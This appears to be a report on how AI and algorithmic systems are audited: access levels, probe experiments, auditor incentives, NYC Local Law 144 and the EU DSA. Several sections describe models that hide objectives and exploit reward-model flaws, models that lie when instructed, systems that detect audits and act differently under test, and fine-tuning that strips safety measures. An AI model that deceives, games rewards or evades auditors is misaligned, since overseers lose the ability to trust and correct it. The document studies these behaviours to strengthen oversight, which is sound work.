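Estimating a gap to within 2 points takes fewer cases than reliably detecting a gap of 2 points. With 4,800 cases per group, the confidence interval for a true gap of that size would include zero about half the time. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 9,800 per group.

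The calculation is the same for a five-line formula and a model with billions of weights. Like the earlier paired test, it does not show what causes the gap, and here the two groups may differ in income or debts as well as address.

Random queries are much weaker evidence that a rare failure never happens. If an auditor sees no failures in n random cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. A chatbot that gives no dangerous answer to 4,800 random questions might still give one in every 1,600, or about 625 a day if it answers a million questions a day. The rate could be higher in real use, because people who want a dangerous answer don't ask questions at random.

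### When the company recognises the test

These calculations assume that the auditor and the customers get answers from the same model. But the bank could send the auditor's applications to a second model that ignores the address. More queries would not reveal this, because an honest bank with one fair model would return the same answers.

A single system can also behave differently under test. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) note in *Accountable Algorithms* that Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. A loan model could detect an audit from the auditor's account, a sudden burst of applications, or invented applicants with no credit history. Casper and colleagues note that if the bank instead adjusts the model to pass tests it has recorded, the underlying flaw can remain. In the invented example, if such tricks halved the outsider's chance of finding a fault,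 the chance of disclosure would fall from 0.27 to 0.135, well below the in-house figure.

Auditors can make deception harder by hiding their queries among those of ordinary customers. This is practical with a public chatbot but difficult with a lender that checks identities. Auditors could instead sample the lender's past decisions, but Kroll and colleagues warn that someone can rewrite a computer's logs to show events that never happened.

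An auditor who sees the weights still needs proof that they belong to the model that makes the decisions, since the bank could show the auditor one set and use another. Kroll and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment, a sealed digital record that fixes the decision rule in advance without revealing it.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues argue that, even when the company is honest, an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't examine a system's parts. A chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request, for example, may come from the model or from a separate filter. Someone who got around the filter would be using a model that the auditor had never tested on its own.

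An auditor with access to the weights can use the model's gradients to search for failures instead of relying on trial and error. The auditor can also test whether further training on a few harmful examples removes the model's safety measures, as it almost entirely did in some experiments. This test matters if the developer plans to release the weights or let customers retrain the model.

Inspecting a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. Thousands of queries might fail to reveal this even if it happens. But if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, the auditor would have stronger evidence that it doesn't.

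Code, documents and training data help in a different way, by sparing the auditor work the developer has already done. A developer may have spent weeks or months on trials to find its settings for further training, and an auditor without those settings would have to repeat the trials. Results of internal tests also let the auditor concentrate on what the company has not examined.

The argument has limits, some of which Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are imperfect, and some black-box attacks on language models are about as effective as attacks that use the weights. Researchers have also broken closed models with attacks they developed on open ones. White-box access therefore makes a thorough audit more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and Casper and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient.

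### The argument that source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

Kroll and colleagues, writing about automated decisions in general, argue that reading the code often fails even when people wrote the program line by line. The Heartbleed security flaw was a common programming error in code that anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years despite expert review and automated checks. A program's behaviour can also depend on other software, the time of day or the computer's settings. In machine learning, as with the bank's loan model, the code also doesn't contain the learned rule.

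Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. An auditor may still be able to prove something about a particular program, especially if its developers designed it to allow such proofs.

Publishing the code also may not prevent cheating. The US government, for example, distributes some visas by lottery. An official could run a lottery program repeatedly until the favoured names came up, and the result would still be consistent with the published code.

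Reading the code is often unnecessary, in their view, because a company can build a system that produces proofs of how it works. With cryptographic tools, including zero-knowledge proofs, the bank could prove that it fixed its rule before it saw the applications and used the same rule for everyone, without revealing the rule. But a rule applied to everyone could still be unfair. Even if the bank proved that the model ignores the address, the model could still penalise applicants through their employer, as in the earlier example.

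### Where the two arguments agree and conflict

Both papers rank black-box testing as the weakest form of examination and say that knowing a system's internals leads to better tests. Kroll's objection to relying on source code does not contradict Casper's case for access to weights, because the learned rule is in the weights. But companies can misuse the objection. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Kroll and colleagues support the doubt about source code, but not replacing it with black-box testing.

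To deal with secrecy, Casper and colleagues want to give auditors access under safeguards, whereas Kroll and colleagues want systems designed so that the important facts about them can be proved while their contents stay hidden. The better approach depends on whether the auditor can state the question exactly in advance. For example, a proof could establish whether a bank used the same model for every applicant. But testing whether anyone can persuade a chatbot to help build a weapon requires an open-ended search, because the auditor may discover a kind of failure that nobody thought to specify.

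Kroll's approach also works best when developers plan for it from the start. If a model is already in use without it, an auditor who needs more information than queries can provide will usually have to ask for access.

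## Experiments on access and on auditors' incentives

Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to see inside a model, and DeAngelo argued that auditors have a reason to please the clients who pay them. Researchers have tested the two ideas separately. They test access by measuring how well auditors detect faults in AI models when the researchers already know what the faults are. The best evidence on incentives comes from factories in India, where economists and a regulator changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors.

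### Trading access for data

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho varied three resources that an auditor might ask for: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries or recorded answers) and compute (the size of the auditor's own program). A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the answer. At higher levels, the auditor also saw the raw score or probabilities behind it, and then the hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output.

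The auditor in these experiments was a small neural network called a probe. The researchers trained it on cases with known answers and tested it on new ones. They ran every combination of access, data and compute 64 times, then drew lines connecting the combinations that worked equally well. If a line connects an auditor that has several layers and few queries to one that has no layers and many queries, a company that refuses to show its model's layers could offer the additional queries instead. If extra queries make no difference, the company has nothing to offer in exchange.

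Goyal and colleagues tried this on three audit tasks.

| Task | Systems audited | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Little help | Large help | Large help if data are plentiful |
| Spot falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Large help | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little help |
| Spot lies | Four language models | Large help from one hidden layer, little from the rest | Helps most without hidden layers | Little help |

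### Fairness gaps

The fairness task is the closest to an audit of the bank's loan model. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". The researchers trained 1,650 classifiers on invented data with five inputs, one of which marked each person's group. They adjusted the training so that some classifiers treated the two groups almost alike and others very differently. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses, which it used to estimate the gap between the groups' average results.

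Full access to the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. This supports the earlier calculation that an outsider can measure such a gap with queries alone.

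One hundred queries may not be enough for the bank. The researchers had trained the probe on 1,155 similar classifiers whose gaps they had measured. An auditor is unlikely to have a thousand comparable loan models with known gaps, and without them would need something closer to the thousands of applications in the earlier calculation.

### Falsified answers

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one it was asked about. The researchers made the cheating hard to spot by choosing the most similar input that produced the opposite result with about the same confidence. It is as if the bank's model refused an applicant, and the bank sent the auditor the approval of an almost identical applicant.

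The probe scored each response for how suspicious it looked. The researchers measured the probe's success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen falsified response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 means the scores separate the two kinds of response perfectly, and 0.50 is no better than chance.

With the predictions alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a bare "approve" contains no information about the application that produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08 to AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and keeps details that later layers lose. Together, these gains raised the average to only about 0.69, which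 would leave many falsified answers undetected.

An auditor with a copy of the weights might do much better by running the query and comparing the result with the one the company reported. Goyal and colleagues did not test that level of access. The developer in their experiment handed over genuine layers from the wrong input. A more determined developer could try to forge the layers too, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single answer.

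### Lies by language models

The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. It drew on recorded conversations in which somebody asked whether a statement was true and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

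| What the probe had | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Looking inside the model was therefore worth slightly more than 30 times as much data. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor looking for this kind of lie could ask to see only the layer nearest the output, and the company could keep the rest of the model secret.

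The effect of limiting access varied from model to model. Given only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more data could make up for the missing layers. A rule that set the level of access based on tests on Gemma could therefore give auditors of Mistral too little access.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who had announced a harmful purpose and making false claims about the model's own character. When a model under similar pressure deliberately chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. More training data often made these results slightly worse. Goyal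 and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be absent when a model lies for other reasons.

### What a simulated auditor leaves out

The researchers gave the probes labelled examples of the exact fault they were meant to detect, which real auditors rarely have. The charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well every combination performs. But a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources, so the results are a minimum for what an auditor could do.

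A probe can't ask a follow-up question, interview an engineer or notice that a file is missing. The experiments also left out training data, documents and logs, so they provide little evidence of how useful outside-the-box access is. They do give lawmakers a good reason not to set one level of access for every audit. An auditor measuring the bank's approval rates may need more applications, while one who suspects the bank of falsifying its answers needs to see more of the model.

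### Looking for an unknown fault

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to work out what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave this task to four human teams in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and it concealed this aim. For instance, it would recommend films or add needless decimal places because it had learned that reward models scored such answers higher.

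Three of the teams had the weights and the training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed to uncover it. Goyal and colleagues treat this difference as a question of access. The result is direct evidence that access helps human auditors, but only one model was tested and only one team lacked access, so a difference in skill or luck could also explain it. The comparison also does not show whether the weights, the training data or both mattered, because the successful teams all had both.

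Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B so that others could study it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They tried two ways of querying the model outside its usual role as an assistant. These had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples in the original work, but the rates were close to zero on the rebuilt model. The researchers also found a signal in the model's internal activity that appeared where the model was exploiting a flaw. They did not repeat the game with human teams, and said they were unsure whether the signal would have led a team to the answer.

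A larger test produced a less favourable result for internal access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

| The agent's tools | Success rate |
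|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked by querying the model. With one of them, the agent exposed a model that praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced lines such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic", which gave the agent a clue to investigate. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate across one such group from 40.2% to 46.9%. They did not help with most of the harder models, but the best query tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest ones.

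In separate tests, several tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that the agent often tried a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour without recognising its importance. A more capable agent or an experienced human might get more from the same internal evidence.

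The AuditBench results are compatible with those of Goyal and colleagues, whose probes had a defined fault and labelled examples, so extra information about the model's internals was easy to use. The AuditBench agent had to guess what might be wrong, and a long list of internal signals gave it more to sort through. The agent also lacked the training data, which the three successful human teams had. For an open-ended search, an outside auditor should ask for time and skilled staff as well as access.

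### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Originally the plant chose and paid the firm. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify each team every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for false reports. These certification and rotation rules were stricter than those in the Illinois law on AI auditors.

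Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
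- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Control plants paid 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit was likely to cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

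The researchers also commissioned repeat measurements at some control plants, where the old audit system remained in place. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

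The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

The plants also polluted less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. The size of the average effect also depends on a few very high readings in the control group, and capping them reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard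 deviations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most because they came as a package. Reported pollution in the treated plants jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise that change. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither the auditors nor the regulator any choice.

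### Choosing the auditor or only paying

Lawmakers who cannot change everything at once need to know whether the conflict of interest comes from who chooses the auditor or who pays. Pensamiento and Valdés separated these two causes in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a laboratory experiment modelled on inspections of suppliers' social responsibility. Participants who played auditors saw incomplete evidence about a firm and reported it as good or bad, for the same fee in every version of the game.

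| Who chose and paid the auditor | Favourable reports, first study | Favourable reports, second study |
|---|---|---|
| The firm did both | 74% | 69% |
| The firm only paid | 60% | 64% |
| The firm did neither | 64% | 62% |

Auditors were more lenient when the firm both chose and paid them, especially when the evidence suggested that the firm was bad. Payment by the firm alone did not have this effect. In the second study the overall differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the effect was still clear where the evidence against the firm was strongest. The auditors seem to have been returning a favour to the firms that chose them, rather than persuading themselves to think better of those firms.

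The firms also rewarded leniency. According to Pensamiento and Valdés's online appendix, in 65% of cases the firm with first choice picked auditors who had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time. It picked stricter auditors in only 34% to 42% of cases. DeAngelo's theory would lead one to expect this selection process, which appeared within six rounds.

The participants were about 20 years old on average and played for tokens, with no career or large contract at stake. They were also given their evidence, so the experiment tested whether auditors report a fault, not whether they work hard enough to find one. Despite these limits, it suggests that taking away a company's choice of auditor could help even if the company still pays.

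### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over most easily to AI audits. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under leading US proposals, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. These proposals include the FRONTIER Act, which members of Congress introduced in July 2026 to succeed the draft Great American AI Act. The Illinois law has the same arrangement. Gujarat's experience suggests that certificates and rotation may not be enough to keep such audits honest.

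Repeat measurements are harder to apply to AI audits. A pollution auditor measures a known substance with a standard method and compares the reading with a legal limit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compares audit systems across industries and notes that nearly all of them have specific standards and rules, whereas outsiders have had trouble getting access to AI products. If a second auditor disagreed with the first about the risk that a chatbot might help someone build a weapon, the first might have made a mistake, or the second might have used a different test.

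The method could work for the bank's loan model. A second auditor could send the same applications to the same version and should get the same decisions, unless the model includes randomness. If each auditor instead drew a new sample, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, two honest auditors' estimates of the gap would usually differ by less than √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. A regulator could investigate larger differences. Because many lenders use such models, the regulator could also assign auditors at random from a pool.

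Random assignment and repeat audits would be harder to use with frontier AI developers. There are only a few such companies, so even randomly assigned auditors would audit the same ones again and might hope for later work from them. Each repeat audit would expose secret material to another group of outsiders, and the developer might replace the model before the second team arrived. A regulator could reduce the exposure of secrets by having the second team work on the company's premises and repeat only a random part of the first audit.

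The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that used the reports. About 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. 3ie, which helped fund the study, attributes the later reform partly to Gujarat's history of court supervision and to wide agreement, even among auditors and industry, that the old system had failed. Under California's AB 1405, a more honest report would go only to the company, so it would put much less pressure on the company to change. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

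### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared what in-house and external auditors find and report when given the same AI system. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a controlled study of 71 auditors, but the study compared their work with and without AI assistance. The Gujarat experiment compared two ways of hiring external auditors and had no in-house group.

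Surveys of published evaluations can't isolate the effect of an evaluator's independence. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources published after the models' release, of which 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, developers tested their own models alongside competitors'. Differences between these groups could reflect the choice of models and questions as much as the evaluator's independence. Developers' own reports also offer few comparisons, because only 8 of the 40 reports on open-weight language models in *The novelty exposed* (2026) include any third-party evaluation.

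Researchers could run part of the missing experiment with models like those in AuditBench. They could give in-house and external teams the same planted faults, first with equal access and then with the access each would normally have, and measure how often each team finds a fault. Measuring how often they report one would be much harder, because admitting to a planted fault does the company no harm. A realistic test would need real faults and a company willing to let researchers see which ones its own auditors had found but not reported.

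## How outside audits have worked under laws already in force

No experiment has compared in-house and outside auditors, but two laws have required outside audits long enough to leave a public record. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first audit reports in late 2024. Under both laws, as in Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor.

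### The bias audit in New York

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion and either replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

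The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In this invented example, the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women:

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 40/40 = 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 30% | 30/40 = 0.75 |

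If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity and for combinations of race and sex, but not for age or disability.

US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

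Under the city's rules, an independent auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, must not work for either, and must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. Auditors do not need a licence, accreditation or any particular training.

The law also gives auditors few rights of access, and none to the code, the model or the training data. Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the tool or what evidence to collect. An auditor can calculate the ratios from a spreadsheet of applicants' sex, race and results, but cannot use it to explain a low ratio or tell whether someone left out inconvenient rows.

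### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites for audits and notices as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report the results:

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
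| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not use hiring software at all. Others may use it but give its score less weight than other factors, so the law doesn't apply. Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies to it. An employer can also send the notice by email or post the audit where the students did not look. But a missing audit may equally mean that the employer has never heard of the law, or that it has commissioned an audit and is hiding the result.

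Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest should have done so. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. This is some evidence that the law changed behaviour, but not that hiring became fairer.

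Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fine, which is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. The published ratios therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

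The results look less favourable in a larger collection of audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year finding 116 audits in 44 reports for *Auditing the Audits* (2025), and 53% of those audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure conflicts with the earlier one less than it seems to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts towards the 53% if only one is below 0.8.

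### Missing data and client control

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues conducted 16 interviews with auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023, in which auditors described how they got their data. Most employers rent their hiring software from vendors, who have no duties under the law. One auditor had to press vendors hard for data and called getting their cooperation one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had kept them from getting data they needed.

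Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, so they wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased. Auditors sometimes guessed these details from applicants' names, although the city's rules forbid it. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is female.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 people applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the tool would have passed between 45 and 95 of the 200 women, depending on how many of those 50 passed. With the men's rate unchanged, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.19. Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that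 the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants instead resemble the known ones, the share falls to 28%.

An auditor may use "test data" if there are too few real records. In one audit, a random-number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results did not show how the tool treats people. Auditors may also combine records from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

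A client first influences an audit by choosing which records to hand over. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". More encouragingly, some clients discussed in the interviews shared little data at first but gave full access once early results pointed to a problem.

Many interviewees already had a business relationship with the companies they audited, and some also sold them advice. Two said advising paid better than auditing. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent, which is hard to reconcile with the city's ban on auditors who work for the employer. Interviews with 16 people can't establish how common any of these practices is, but they do show that auditors disagreed about what independence means. Professional bodies that might set common standards,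 including an international association of algorithm auditors, were only starting to form.

### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

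Complaints often did not reach the department either. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the test calls. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. Candidates who don't know that software rejected their application are unlikely to complain.

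The law may be partly to blame, since Wright and colleagues read it as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. But the department could have done more with the powers it had. According to DLA Piper, it had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

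In 2026, the department gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes algorithmic decisions as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their hiring tools. These changes make enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, though the department is also prioritizing pricing, subscriptions and customer service. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025.

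### What Article 37 requires of the largest platforms

The DSA places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content, explain how their recommender systems choose what to show, and offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Under Article 37, each must pay an outside auditor to check at least once a year whether it complies with these and other duties.

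Auditors have a legal right of access to all relevant data and to the platform's premises, and the platform must answer their questions. This is much wider access than New York auditors have. The platform may not obstruct the audit or unduly influence it. Auditors must keep what they learn confidential, but this duty may not hinder the audit.

Article 37 also contains detailed rules on conflicts of interest:

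- The auditor must be independent of the platform and have proven expertise in risk management.
- For 12 months before and after the audit, it may not sell the platform other services related to the matters it audits.
- It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion, it must explain why. A platform whose result is not fully positive has one month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them.

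The platform sends the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator. It may remove confidential information and details that would endanger security or harm users from the version it later publishes, but it must give the regulators its reasons for each removal. Google (2025), for instance, labels its published audit of Google Play a "Non-Confidential Version". In Illinois, by contrast, the company may give the state the same redacted copy it gives the public.

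### The first two rounds of results

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). In that round, every platform except Wikipedia received an adverse or qualified overall opinion (Compact, *From regulation to reality*). In the second round, in late 2025, 19 of the 23 platforms in scope received negative opinions, and two others, Temu and XNXX, had not published with the rest (Compact, 2026).

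These totals make the auditors seem stricter than they were, because failing a single duty can make the overall opinion negative. The results for individual duties were mostly good, according to figures from KPMG (2026), which audits some of the platforms itself:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

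Each column adds up to 100%, so the figures appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. The platforms may have improved between the two rounds, but the table would also look better if auditors gave no conclusion on duties that had previously received a negative one, even if the platforms had changed nothing.

### How auditors tested recommender systems

Auditors tested the same legal duty in very different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The DSA requires platforms that offer several recommender options to let users select and change their preferred option at any time. On YouTube, EY changed the settings and compared the recommendations before and after. On Facebook and Instagram, EY reported that the control was available and easy to reach, which does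 not establish that it changes what users see. KPMG could not get enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's system to determine whether the settings had worked properly throughout the year.

Tests of other duties were similarly uneven. Platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are under 18. EY wrote that it had checked "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube distinguishes minors from adults, but published neither a method nor an error rate. For Meta's platforms, it accepted the age users gave. Children can lie about their age, so this check would miss many of the users the rule is meant to protect.

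Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached less favourable conclusions, while those who gave broad assurances with little published support reached positive ones. If that pattern holds more widely, a platform would benefit from hiring an auditor who asks fewer questions. The comparison covers only four reports, and the confidential versions of those reports may describe better tests.

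Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users, let them watch and click, and record what the platform recommends. This could answer some of the open questions without access to the code. For example, auditors could use a simulated 15-year-old to test whether a platform chooses advertisements based on the videos the account has watched. They would have to continue the test through the year because platforms change their systems often. Small choices, such as session length, can also alter the result.

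Relying on the platform's own explanations is riskier. In a study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

### When the Commission is already investigating

In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give an opinion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission was already investigating these platforms. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include the large audit firms, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

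FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, did not follow that advice. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI still gave negative conclusions on parts of both duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately but could not produce the document.

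X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 platforms in the first round, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

X may have had other reasons for the change, and one case isn't enough to show that critical auditors usually lose their clients. But it does show that Article 37 lets a platform replace a critical auditor after a single year, and according to DeAngelo's theory, that threat makes auditors lenient. Unlike the ten-year limit, assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would protect against it.

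The industry body's reason for withholding conclusions is also weak, because auditors rarely see all the evidence and can state what they relied on, as FTI did. Albert reports that the Commission had not formally objected to the practice by December 2025, although the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel had questioned its legal basis. If auditors keep withholding conclusions, audits will be least informative where there is most reason to suspect a violation.

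The Commission can still act on its own findings. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, while its investigation of X's systemic risks continued.

### Secrecy, weak rules and weak enforcement

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No right to the code, model or data; depends on the employer and vendor | A right to all relevant data, premises and answers |
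| Choice and payment | The employer chooses and pays | The platform chooses and pays |
| Standards | An exact formula, but no limit on the result | Broad duties with few agreed tests |
| After a bad result | The employer must publish it but may keep using the tool | The platform must respond within a month; the Commission can investigate and fine it |
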